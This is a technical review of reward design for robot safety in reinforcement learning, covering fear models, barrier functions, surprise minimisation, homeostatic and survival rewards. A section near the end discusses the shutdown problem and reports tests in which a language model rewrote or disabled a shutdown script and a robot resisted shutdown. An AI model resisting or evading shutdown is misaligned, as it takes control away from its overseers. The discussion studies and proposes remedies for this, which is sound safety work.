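*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes agents that learn to avoid disasters, then forget them and repeat them. The agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return from each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. A DQN learns from a store of recent experience, which contains many accidents early in training. As the policy improves, accidents become rare and newer experience replaces the old ones in the store. Nothing then keeps the estimates for dangerous actions low, and the policy can drift back towards them until it has another accident. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the penalty leaves the store along with the accident.

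Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network, the fear model, with its own records:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last *k* states before it into a danger store and all earlier states into a safe store. The number *k* is the *fear radius*.
2. After every step, the fear model trains on a batch that is half danger states, labelled 1, and half safe states, labelled 0. It learns to output a score *F* between 0 and 1 for the risk of a catastrophe within *k* steps.
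3. The algorithm subtracts this score, multiplied by a *fear factor* λ, from the DQN's learning target, the number towards which the DQN adjusts its estimate for an action.

The new target is

*y* = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − λ*F*(*s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the state that follows and *V* is the DQN's own estimate of the best return from there. This has the same effect as an extra reward of −λ*F*. The danger store never discards anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

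Lipton and colleagues call *F* a probability, but training the fear model on batches that are half danger states and half safe states inflates it. If only one state in a hundred is a danger state, a state with an average 1% risk would score about 0.5. The score ranks states by risk, but it isn't an accurate probability of danger.

The method must recognise a catastrophe after it happens. Like a collision penalty, the fear penalty is intrinsic only if the robot can do this with its own sensors.

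The simplest test, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a slope between positions 0 and 1. Each step moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise, and gives a reward equal to the player's height. Going past either end is fatal. The best policy is to climb to a safe distance from the top and hover there. The DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it switched to always moving right, and it kept dying periodically. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

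The second test was Cart-Pole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. A fear radius of 5 sometimes failed. On the bad runs, the fear model gave a score above zero only in the last five moves before a fall, when it was too late to recover. Widening the radius to 20 gave the agent time to recover. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, but this did no better than the plain DQN.

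They then tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than the plain DQN in all three. They also died less often in Asteroids, but about as often in Seaquest, where the researchers suggest the agent may have found a way of playing that loses lives to gain points. So a fear penalty can speed up learning without making the agent safer. None of the tests involved a robot.

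### What the fear penalty can cost

A penalty for danger could also make a robot worse at its job, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance it can lose. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy for the task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then a policy that is optimal with the fear penalty loses at most λε in average task reward per step, where λ is the weight on the penalty.

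The proof compares the original best policy with the best policy under the penalised reward. The penalty lowers the original policy's score by at most λε per step. That policy is still available, so the new best policy must have at least as high a penalised score. The penalty only subtracts, so the new policy's task reward is at least as high as its penalised score.

With the Atari fear factor of 0.5 and ε = 2%, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. With the Adventure Seeker factor of 40, the same ε allows a loss of 0.8 out of a possible 1, so the guarantee is weak. The theorem also limits only the lost task reward, not the number of accidents.

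The assumption that a good policy rarely goes near danger is reasonable for a game character on a cliff, but less so for the delivery robot if the only lift has a narrow door, because every successful trip then passes within a few steps of a collision. Jobs that require touch have a similar problem. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot hand trained only with a penalty on impact force learned to avoid all contact.

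A strong safety guarantee instead requires a large fear factor, λ. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets an upper bound on acceptable fear and derives a penalty large enough that any drive ending in a safety violation earns less than any drive that stays safe. The penalty must therefore exceed the largest possible difference in task reward between two drives, which is 100 when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If λ is 100, the limit on lost performance from Lipton and colleagues guarantees nothing once the best policy spends 1% of its time in danger. An engineer can have both a tight limit on lost performance and a penalty this large only if the job almost never brings the robot near danger.

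Their second theorem covers errors in the fear model. The extra loss from these errors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. But the proof measures the errors on the states the robot visits and assumes that the training examples come from the same mix of states. An appendix adds a further term because that mix changes as the policy changes. The mix changes much more in a building with different hazards, so the theorem gives no useful assurance there.

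### A reward modelled on pain

In the master's thesis *Pain-Inspired Intrinsic Reward For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Richardson (2018) aimed to remove the need for an engineer to define harm for each task. A simulated wheeled robot had to dodge flying balls that arrived in less than two seconds on average. The robot could drive left or right at full or half speed, or stay still.

The first component detects blows without a force sensor. A neural network learns to predict the robot's next state (its position, orientation and speeds) from its current state and action. Richardson recorded 200,000 random moves in a safe environment and trained the network on 160,000 of them. In use, the network makes 64 slightly different predictions, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is. If the robot's actual state differs from the average prediction by much more than this uncertainty explains,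 something has probably hit it. Richardson set the threshold for this difference by comparing the detector's output with the simulator's record of collisions, so the method still relied on some outside knowledge of harm. In 150 test simulations, the detector raised no false alarms and missed 10 hits.

The second component is a recurrent network that predicts collisions from video. It keeps a memory of earlier frames, so it can estimate a ball's path from one new image at a time. Richardson trained it on 2,274 videos labelled by the blow detector. It predicted correctly on 91% of frames and ran 65 times a second, compared with 5 for an earlier model by Sur and Ben Amor. He paired it with a simple rule that moved the robot left or right at random when a collision seemed likely, and this solved the task with one ball.

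The reinforcement learning experiment used eight balls and based its reward on the blow detector rather than the collision predictor. When the detector's output passed the threshold on a step, the robot lost points in proportion to that output. Other steps earned zero, unless the robot got through the whole simulation untouched, in which case every step earned 1 point. The robot was therefore penalised only after a hit, and the policy had to learn to anticipate hits by itself.

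It mostly failed to do so. Richardson compared the trained policies with five fixed ones, each repeating a single action, and a sixth that acted at random. The best trained policies were hit less often than five of these six, but only did about as well as the best of them. He suggests that the task may be too hard and that the slow simulator limited how much he could test. The experiment leaves open whether a reward based on the predictor's warnings would have worked better. Lipton and colleagues' results on the fear radius suggest that it might have, since their agents needed warnings well before a fall.

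Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, also base part of the reward on pain. Their agents use a hidden Markov model, which estimates an unobserved condition from a series of observations, to infer a "pain-belief" that becomes part of the reward. They tested the agents in grid worlds, which are much simpler than Richardson's dodging task.

### Barrier functions

When an engineer knows the limit, the robot doesn't have to learn it from accidents. Suppose a knee joint can safely turn between −1 and 1 radian. A *barrier function* *h* is a score that is positive inside the safe range, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the knee, a simple choice is

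*h* = 1 − θ²

where θ is the joint angle. To keep the joint in range, it is enough that

*ḣ* + κ*h* ≥ 0

at all times. Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and κ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition lets the safety margin shrink, but only at a rate in proportion to how much of it is left. With κ = 1, a knee at 0.5 radians may turn towards its limit at up to 0.75 radians per second. At 0.9 radians the maximum is about 0.11, and at the limit it is zero. A joint that starts in the safe range and always obeys the condition never leaves it.

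Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, turn the left-hand side into a reward:

*r*′ = *r* + *ḣ* + κ*h*

With κ = 1, the robot loses 0.71 points when a knee at 0.9 radians turns towards its limit at 0.5 radians per second, and gains 1.09 points when the knee turns back at the same speed. A penalty based on the angle alone would be the same in both cases. The robot can calculate the reward from its joint sensors and the angle limits in its specifications, so the reward is intrinsic and works in any building.

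They tested two kinds of barrier. The quadratic barrier, shown above for the knee, gives the most reward at the centre of the range. The exponential barrier is nearly flat across the range and drops steeply near the limits, so it leaves the robot freer to move.

The new term looks like potential-based shaping, because *ḣ* is the change in a score of the state. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is the score and γ is the discount factor. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) cites the classical result that, without further assumptions, only this form is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Over one time step of length Δ*t*, the barrier reward is

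[*h*(*s*′) − (1 − κΔ*t*) *h*(*s*)] / Δ*t*

The barrier reward would match the potential-based form only if 1 − κΔ*t* equalled 1/γ. But 1 − κΔ*t* is less than 1, and 1/γ is at least 1, so the reward is never potential-based.

The difference can change what the robot does. With the quadratic barrier and κ = 1, a knee held still earns 1 point per step at the centre and 0.19 at 0.9 radians. Suppose the robot has to crouch under a table with its knees at 0.9, which is within the safe range, and the task gives 0.5 points more per step for crouching. The robot would still earn more by standing. The exponential barrier largely avoids this because it is nearly flat inside the range. Changing the robot's behaviour can also be deliberate. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* uses a penalty for being near obstacles to replace a best policy that almost touches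 them with one that leaves a gap.

### Barrier rewards in simulation and on a robot dog

Nilaksh and colleagues report that training was 1.4 to 2.8 times faster with barrier rewards than with the standard reward, and that motor effort fell to as little as 50–60% of the standard level. Both results come from simulations, mostly of walking machines, repeated with ten random seeds. With the exponential barrier, the humanoid learned 1.56 times faster and needed about 49% of the standard effort. With the quadratic barrier, it learned about as fast as with the standard reward.

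Effort is measured as energy used divided by the square of the average speed, so running 1.41 times as fast on the same energy halves the score. The robots with barrier rewards did run faster, so part of their gain came from speed, not gentler use of the motors. The researchers also searched for the best barrier settings, which may have given the new rewards an advantage. Their two main measures, effort and training speed, don't measure how often a joint passed its limit.

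The researchers then trained a policy with the exponential barrier reward for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. In simulation, it used 78% of the energy of the standard policy and moved more smoothly. On the real robot, the standard policy made the legs unstable and the robot fell, then recovered by itself. The policy with the barrier reward followed its commands without falling, after half as much training. These results are encouraging, but the hardware comparison is based on example runs, with no count of falls over many trials.

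Nilaksh and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't guarantee safety during training or afterwards. They also tested barriers only on joint angles and suggest trying joint speeds. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns more generally that a robot trained with barrier rewards can still break the limit, particularly early in training or in conditions it hasn't met. The result also depends heavily on the weight of the barrier term, because too little fails to prevent violations and too much makes the robot overcautious.

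### Filtering actions during training

A stricter use of a barrier is to correct the robot's actions before it carries them out. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action against the barrier condition and, if the action breaks it, substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it. Suppose *h* is the delivery robot's distance from a wall and the engineer sets κ = 1. Half a metre from the wall, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes approaching at 1.5, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

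Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter of this kind and a barrier reward together, but only in simulated training. CBF stands for control barrier function, a barrier whose condition takes into account the commands available to the robot. Their reward penalises the policy for proposing actions that break the condition. It also includes the term

exp(−‖*v* − *v*_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

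where *v* is the velocity that the policy proposed, *v*_safe is the filter's version and σ sets how quickly the penalty grows. The term is 0 when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. The policy thus learns to propose actions that need no correction, so that the finished robot can run without the filter. This matters for humanoids, which have limited computing power and noisy sensors.

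Yang and colleagues tested the two components separately. A simulated agent had to cross a flat area with obstacles, and each finished policy ran in 1,000 random layouts. The figures in brackets are for agents whose motion was also subject to random disturbances:

| Training method | Success with a filter in the test | Success without a filter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and filter | 99.0% (99.0%) | 92.7% (91.7%) |
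| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% (87.6%) |
| Filter only | 98.8% (96.7%) | 38.7% (36.8%) |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% (55.0%) |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent with no safety training. The filter had always corrected its mistakes, so the agent had never learned to avoid them. The reward accounts for nearly all the safety that remained without the filter. Without disturbances, adding the filter to the reward raised success by 0.8 points, or eight layouts out of a thousand, which could easily be chance. With disturbances, the gain was 4.1 points, which is more convincing. The filter helped more clearly during training, when the agents that had it learned faster and avoided violations.

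In this task the barrier term was multiplied by 100, while reaching the goal gave 1 point and progress gave at most 20 points per step. With σ = 0.5, the correction term alone took about 63 points from a proposal that differed from the filter's version by 0.5 units of speed. Results that depend on such a large weight might not carry over to another task without retuning.

The theory behind barriers assumes continuous control, but a simulator advances in steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the filter formula still works for small steps, with an error that vanishes as the steps shrink. Their proof covers a simple machine that moves at exactly the commanded speed, which a humanoid does only approximately.

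They then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid and copied them to the real robot without further training. In the first test, an operator steered the robot toward obstacles, which a camera located and the software treated as cylinders. The robot changed its own speed and avoided them with no filter running. In the second, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step, to stop the robot from stubbing its toe. The robot couldn't see the stairs and judged them from its joints and balance. With the new training it climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while the policy trained without it caught its feet and stumbled. The robot also climbed two kinds of outdoor concrete stairs.

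These hardware results are demonstrations and don't include success rates over repeated trials. The stair training also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty on foot force, so the stair results can't be attributed to the barrier alone. During training, the barrier used obstacle and step positions from the simulator, which makes the reward auxiliary rather than intrinsic.

### Unfamiliar places and unknown limits

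A learned predictor needs examples of harm. The agents in Adventure Seeker could fall off the hill while they learned, but a few such falls could destroy a full-sized humanoid. Richardson acknowledges that his collision predictor needs many harmful collisions. Simulation can provide them without damaging a robot, but the robot then learns only about accidents that the simulator can reproduce.

A predictor can also be confidently wrong. A fear model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for any input, even one unlike anything in its training. If the delivery robot has learned from collisions with solid walls and comes to a glass door, the model may give the clear view ahead a low score, as it would an empty corridor. Richardson's blow detector measures its own uncertainty, but he warns that one trained on flat ground might still miss many blows on sand. If its predictions vary more there, larger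 prediction errors will fall within its uncertainty and not be detected as blows. Tests are needed to show whether such a predictor works in a particular new place.

Barriers avoid this problem for limits that belong to the robot. The knee has the same range in every building, and the motors have the same maximum temperature, for which engineers have also built barrier terms. But the robot has to locate an obstacle before it can calculate the distance to it. Yang and colleagues assume that the user supplies the barrier, and leave perception-based barriers and automatic barrier discovery to future work. Their humanoid kept clear of obstacles that it could locate with its camera and treat as cylinders. This method would also fail with a glass door if the camera didn't detect it. And no one would think to write a barrier for a lamp cord caught on a pitcher, because no one had planned to measure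 the pull on the cord.

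## Rewarding survival and stable conditions

Some researchers reward a robot for keeping conditions stable, rather than using a fear model, which has to learn from accidents, or a barrier function, which needs an engineer who knows the limit. They assume that most accidents disturb stable conditions. The reward can depend on how familiar the robot's observations are, or on how close its battery charge and motor temperature are to their ideal values. The simplest version gives the robot one point for every step on which it still works.

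### Minimising surprise

In Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, the reward is higher when the agent's situation resembles those it has already been in. SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. As the agent acts, it fits a probability model *p* to the states it has visited since the episode began. Its reward for reaching a state *s* is

*r* = log *p*(*s*)

A state that the model considers likely therefore earns more than an unlikely one. In the robot experiments, the model describes each measurement by its average so far, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. For a single measurement the reward is then

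*r* = −log σ − (*s* − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose a humanoid's torso has been upright on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians. Standing upright on the next step earns a reward of about 3. If the torso tips by 0.2 radians, the second term is 8 and the reward drops to about -5, so the robot gets a penalty before it hits the floor.

Because the model changes after every step, the same posture can earn different rewards at different times. If the humanoid falls and lies on the floor for long enough, lying down becomes familiar and standing up becomes surprising. Standard learning algorithms, however, assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. Berseth and colleagues solve this by making the model part of the state. The policy receives μ, σ and the number of steps so far along with the ordinary measurements, which is enough to calculate both the next reward and the next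 version of the model. The policy can also learn to accept some surprise now if this makes later states more predictable. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter, which is unfamiliar at first but protects it from changing weather.

The reward was tested in a small version of Tetris, two scenarios from the video game Doom, a maze with pursuing enemies and several simulated tasks with a two-dimensional humanoid. In Tetris, where a neglected board fills with ever-changing patterns, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward from the game. In Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs.

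The humanoid tasks are closest to robot safety. In one, the humanoid began each attempt sliding towards the edge of a cliff and learned to brace itself against the ground. In another, it learned to stay on a narrow pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. In a third, it learned to jump forward on a platform moving backwards at 1 metre per second. The reward reduced falls in all three tasks, averaged over 12 training runs. Agents with a curiosity bonus, which rewards novelty instead of familiarity, jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

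Berseth and colleagues also added the surprise term to an ordinary reward for walking. The humanoid learned faster and fell less often. It improved further when the model began with eight recordings of walking, so that walking was unsurprising from the start.

All of this took place in simulation. Other researchers have since tested surprise minimisation on unseen game levels.

### Sitting still somewhere dull

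A robot rewarded for avoiding surprise could do so most reliably by staying somewhere nothing happens. A delivery robot parked in a dark cupboard, for example, would get almost the same sensor readings for ever. Berseth and colleagues agree that their method may find such trivial solutions in environments where nothing happens unless the agent acts. They argue that the real world is unstable, and that an agent has to counteract weather, other agents and accidental pushes.

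They measured this by comparing how varied the states were under different policies. In one Doom scenario, the surprise-minimising agent reduced the estimated variety by 43 units compared with random play, while a novelty-seeking agent left it almost unchanged. The game already supplied about as much variety as an agent could create. In Berzerk, an Atari game, surprise minimisation reduced the estimate by only 3 units and novelty seeking raised it by 17. They expected their reward to work poorly in games like Berzerk.

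The reply is convincing for a humanoid on a pedestal, which has to keep balancing, but less so for the delivery robot, because instability may only make the robot work harder to reach the cupboard. In the maze experiment, the best outcome was to reach a room that the enemies couldn't enter and stay there. The agent needed an extra exploration bonus to find this room, but once inside it had no reason to leave. A useful robot therefore also needs a task reward.

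The choice of sensors can also undermine the reward. A crowd of people does not register as surprising if the robot has no camera, and a robot that can see a busy street through its camera may avoid windows because the changing view is surprising.

Hiding in a stable place, such as a cupboard, is harder for a robot because its battery keeps draining. Belikov proposes using energy limits to address a similar problem with empowerment, where an agent can get stuck playing with a switch that has many settings. Actions would use up energy, and the motors would become unreliable when energy ran low. The agent would then lose control over what happens next, so its empowerment would fall, giving it a reason to recharge. He has not yet reported a test of this idea.

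### Keeping the body near its set points

Homeostasis is the process by which an animal keeps its temperature, water and energy within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward. They start from the *drive*, a measure of how far the body is from its ideal condition:

*d* = (Σ |*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

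Each *hᵢ* is an internal quantity, such as battery charge, and *hᵢ*\* is its ideal value, or *set point*. The numbers *n* and *m* control the shape of the function. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the ideal condition. The reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

*r* = *d*(now) − *d*(next)

Suppose the delivery robot's only set point is a charge of 100%. A trip that uses 50 points of charge earns −50, and restoring them at the charging dock earns +50. Without discounting, the total is zero even if the robot waits a week to recharge, so the reward gives it no reason to keep the battery full.

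With a discount factor of 0.9 and the recharge one step after the loss, the total is −50 + 0.9 × 50 = −5. If the robot waits ten steps, the total is about −33. In general, the discounted total equals

*d*₀ − (1 − γ)(*d*₁ + γ*d*₂ + γ²*d*₃ + …)

where *d*₀ is the drive at the start. The robot can't change *d*₀, so it earns the most by keeping future drives small. This is the framework's main theorem, that maximising the reward and minimising deviations from the set points are the same problem. As γ approaches 1, the second part vanishes, which is why the proof requires discounting.

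This reward equals a potential-based shaping term, *d*(now) − γ*d*(next), minus a small penalty of (1 − γ)*d*(next) for being away from the set points. The shaping term gives the robot immediate feedback on whether it is getting closer to the set points, but only the penalty changes which policy is best. This may explain why the change in drive worked best when Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several homeostatic rewards for simulated agents with continuous motor control in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*.

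The reward for recharging depends on the rest of the body as well as the battery. Suppose the battery is 30 points below its set point, the motors are at their ideal temperature, and *n* and *m* are 2. Adding 10 points of charge reduces the drive from 30 to 20, for a reward of 10. If the motors are 40 degrees too hot, the same charge reduces the drive from 50 to 44.7, for a reward of only 5.3. With the battery 60 points low and the motors equally hot, the reward is 8.1. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a similar pattern in animals, in which a need makes whatever satisfies it more valuable and an unrelated need can make it less valuable.

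For a robot, however, these numbers depend on treating one degree as equivalent to one point of charge. An engineer has to choose this ratio as well as the set points.

AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* notes that robots already monitor their batteries, motor heat and wear, and that the harder step is to let these conditions influence learning rather than just trigger preset responses. A preset rule can send a homeostatic robot back to its dock at 20% charge, but learning can also let it prepare for needs in advance. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an animal heard a bell before every exposure to cold and learned to start shivering at the bell, accepting a small rise in temperature to prevent a larger drop. A robot could similarly learn to charge before a long trip or cool its motors before a ramp.

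But the robot can learn this only if the benefit arrives soon enough. At ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a recharge 100 seconds away is discounted to about 0.004% of its value.

### From simulated animals to robots

In the original theory, the body doesn't change unless the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its set point can stop for good, which is the cupboard problem again. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) let the internal state drift continuously in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, so the agent has to keep correcting it. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, with a simulated agent that needed two resources from different places. It could walk, run, eat or rest, and it tired both from moving and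 from going too long without sleep. It learned to keep its internal state under control.

A robot's power sources may also be in different places in a new building. Yoshida (2025) hypothesises that a memory of recent body readings would help a homeostatic agent adapt, because the readings show which recent actions worked. He examined this in computer experiments with a simple choice task whose outcomes changed. *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots* describes robots that adjust the link between their sensors and motors to restore homeostasis after the environment changes, but leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

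As early as 1997, Ogata and Sugano described a robot that looks after itself. According to Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, the robot evaluated its motor temperature, battery level and other signals as it ran, and learned to avoid undesirable ones.

Recent evidence from hardware is limited. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin cite a 2024 study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi as showing that homeostatic reinforcement learning works in real-world systems. *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making* reports results for a related method on Mini, a social robot. The researchers trained the model in simulation and then ran it on the robot for 300 steps. Mini's well-being score started at 50 out of 100 and stayed at around 90 for most of the run. It couldn't reach 100 because the robot could correct only one need at a time while the others grew. Mini's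 needs were hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue, all simulated in software, so the experiment shows that a policy for balancing needs can move from simulation to a robot, but not that it protects the hardware.

### A reward derived from the chance of survival

Set points are a designer's guess about what keeps a robot working. Yoshida's 2016 paper starts from survival itself. Suppose the robot has a probability *P* of still working after each step, which depends on its current state. Its chance of surviving a whole trip is the product of these probabilities. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, and reinforcement learning maximises sums, so the natural reward is

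*r* = log *P*(still working at the next step)

A robot with a 99% chance of surviving each of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. If its reward at each step is the logarithm of its chance of surviving that step, its total reward is 100 × log 0.99 ≈ −1.005, which is the logarithm of its chance of surviving all 100.

When trips vary, the match is only approximate. Yoshida proves that the expected total reward is a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall survival probability. Suppose one policy gives a 50% chance of survival on every trip, while another gives 100% on half of its trips and 10% on the rest. The second survives more often, 55% of the time, but the robot would choose the first because its average total reward is higher, at −0.69 compared with −1.15. The reward can therefore favour consistent odds over a higher average chance of survival.

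Yoshida tested it on an agent in a 3 × 3 grid. The agent's battery lost 1 point per step and gained 5 whenever the agent ate food. Survival was most likely at a charge of 60, and eating a poisonous object halved the chance of surviving that step. Without being told which object was which, the agent learned to eat the food, avoid the poison and keep its charge near 60. An agent acting at random lasted no more than about 25 steps. The designer still supplied the survival probabilities, which for a real robot would have to come from data on failures.

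### When a penalty makes failure attractive

Training episodes often end when a robot falls or crashes, and the robot then earns nothing more. This is a loss only if its future rewards would have been positive overall. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward that continues indefinitely adds up to 100 times its per-step value. A robot that earns +1 for each step it survives therefore loses up to 100 points by falling. A robot that earns −0.2 per step would total −20 if it continued indefinitely, so it gains by falling unless the penalty for a fall is more than 20 points.

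The two robots' rewards may otherwise be identical. If every episode lasted equally long, adding 1.2 points to each step would raise every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy would stay the same. The added points change the best policy here because the robot's actions determine how long the episode lasts.

The delivery robot has this problem. It loses 2 points per step and 200 for a collision. At a discount factor of 0.99, it also loses a total of 200 points if it wanders the building forever. If the robot can't find its goal, crashing immediately scores the same as continuing, and even a tiny extra penalty for heat or motor effort makes crashing the better choice.

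Berseth and colleagues found that their agents learned to end episodes early. In Doom, the agents learned to die as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting position. In Tetris, they stacked pieces in one tower to end the game. The Tetris reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so an extra step can never raise the total. The researchers had to make the Doom player invulnerable and let Tetris episodes continue after a loss.

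For continuous measurements such as joint angles, the reward's sign can depend on the units. In the earlier example, a humanoid standing upright earned about +3 points per step. If the engineer recorded its tilt in degrees instead of radians, the standard deviation would be 2.9 instead of 0.05, and the same posture would earn −1.05. The robot would then have a reason to end the episode instead of staying up.

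Heavy penalties may cause similar trouble in ordinary robot training. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a moderate penalty on power cut power use by more than 30% with slightly less accurate speed tracking, but that training failed once the penalty's weight exceeded 10. The paper describes the reward at those weights as ill-defined. One possible explanation is that the robot incurred less penalty by falling than by walking.

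Yoshida's survival reward is never positive either, and his episodes ended at death, yet the agent learned to live because a well-charged agent would avoid very little penalty by dying. The reward is zero at a charge of 60. Even if the charge were always 5 points off, the penalties would total only 0.5 at his discount factor of 0.95, less than the immediate penalty of 0.69 for eating the poison.

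*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. It defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations, and shows that the agent treats death like a permanent state with a reward of zero. The agent avoids an action that leads to certain death if all rewards are non-negative and another action has positive value, but takes the fatal action if all rewards are negative. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

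Engineers can prevent a robot from seeking failure by penalising failure heavily, using episodes of fixed length or adding a survival bonus. But too large a bonus makes it more rewarding for the robot to keep going than to finish its task. If the delivery robot received more than 4 points per step for surviving, it would gain more than 2 points per step overall, and roaming the corridors for ever would earn more than the 200 points for arriving and ending the trip.

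### Survival rewards and the off switch

A robot that earns 1 point for every step alive may lose up to 100 points when someone switches it off. If it could avoid this by staying out of the person's reach, losing only 10 points for delayed deliveries, it would earn more by doing so. Martin and colleagues connect their theorems to this *shutdown problem*, in which an agent's drive to preserve itself gives it a reason to resist being turned off. Since the drive depends on the reward range, they tentatively suggest designing an agent with negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. The easiest way for a 60-kilogram humanoid to stop working might be to fall down the stairs, where it could hit someone.

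Removing the survival bonus doesn't remove a robot's incentive to stay on. Chin (2026) argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that self-preservation follows from having almost any goal, because a machine that has been switched off can't finish its task. The delivery robot earns 200 points for arriving, so it loses them if someone stops it on the way. Chin cites 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 language model rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. In December 2025 the group tested a robot and again saw some resistance, which instructions reduced but did not eliminate. Chin stresses that the researchers designed these situations to provoke such behaviour, and that the results don't show a will to live.

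A policy that only controls a robot's legs has no chance to learn to avoid the off switch if no one ever switches the robot off in simulation. Once the policy is copied to the real robot, it no longer uses the reward. The risk that a robot will avoid being switched off is greater if it keeps learning after deployment, or if it plans ahead using the reward and a model that includes the switch's effect.

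Some researchers nevertheless want robots to have a stake in their own survival. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes Man and Damasio's view that feelings arise from the need to survive and could give machines a more general intelligence. On this view, a robot that people keep in good condition doesn't need feelings. But a robot with a strong need to look after itself would have more to lose from being switched off.

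A homeostatic reward gives a weaker and more variable incentive to survive than a survival bonus does. By the formula for its discounted total, the robot's future reward can't exceed its current drive. A fully charged robot at its set point would lose no future reward if it shut down, while one that is 50 points short and about to reach its dock would lose nearly 50 points.

Chin recommends shutdown mechanisms that work without the agent's agreement, and objectives that make agents indifferent to interruption, an approach proposed earlier by Orseau and Armstrong and by Soares and colleagues. Designers could create this indifference by giving the robot, when it is switched off, the return it would have expected from continuing. The robot with the survival bonus would receive 100 points and so have no reason to avoid the switch or to press it. This credit must apply only when a person intervenes,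 because if it also applied to crashes, the survival reward would no longer discourage them.

### Paying for time alive or penalising damage

With a survival bonus, the engineer doesn't need to list the ways a robot can fail, because anything that stops the robot, including a hazard no one foresaw, reduces its future reward. However, a robot with a cracked leg that still walks earns the same bonus as one in perfect condition. The bonus also gives almost no warning of slow damage, such as the robot dog's overheating, because discounting shrinks the reward lost in a distant shutdown to almost nothing.

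A damage penalty gives the robot feedback on harm as it happens, but the engineer has to decide what counts as damage and how heavily to penalise it. These choices can make the robot needlessly cautious. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a real four-legged robot trained with a penalty for motor overheating. Carrying 3 kilograms, it walked for long periods with every motor below its temperature limit. But it kept to conservative postures even when its motors were cool, which limited it on steep slopes and stairs. Newer motor-temperature rewards, such as that of Ségas and colleagues, penalise the temperatures the motors are heading towards.

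Engineers could use Yoshida's reward to set the size of a damage penalty. When the chance of failure on a step is small, the logarithm of the survival probability is almost exactly the negative of that chance. A load that adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure should therefore carry a penalty of 0.001 points, and the engineer can choose the reward for a delivery on the same scale.

Estimating the risk is harder, because a robot can't learn it from its own experience. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer an idealised learning agent survives in a dangerous environment, the more confident it becomes that the environment is safe, since only its own death could teach it otherwise. A delivery robot that has taken the narrow passage 500 times without breaking down has the same problem. It would need records from other robots that did break down, or from tests that run parts until they fail.

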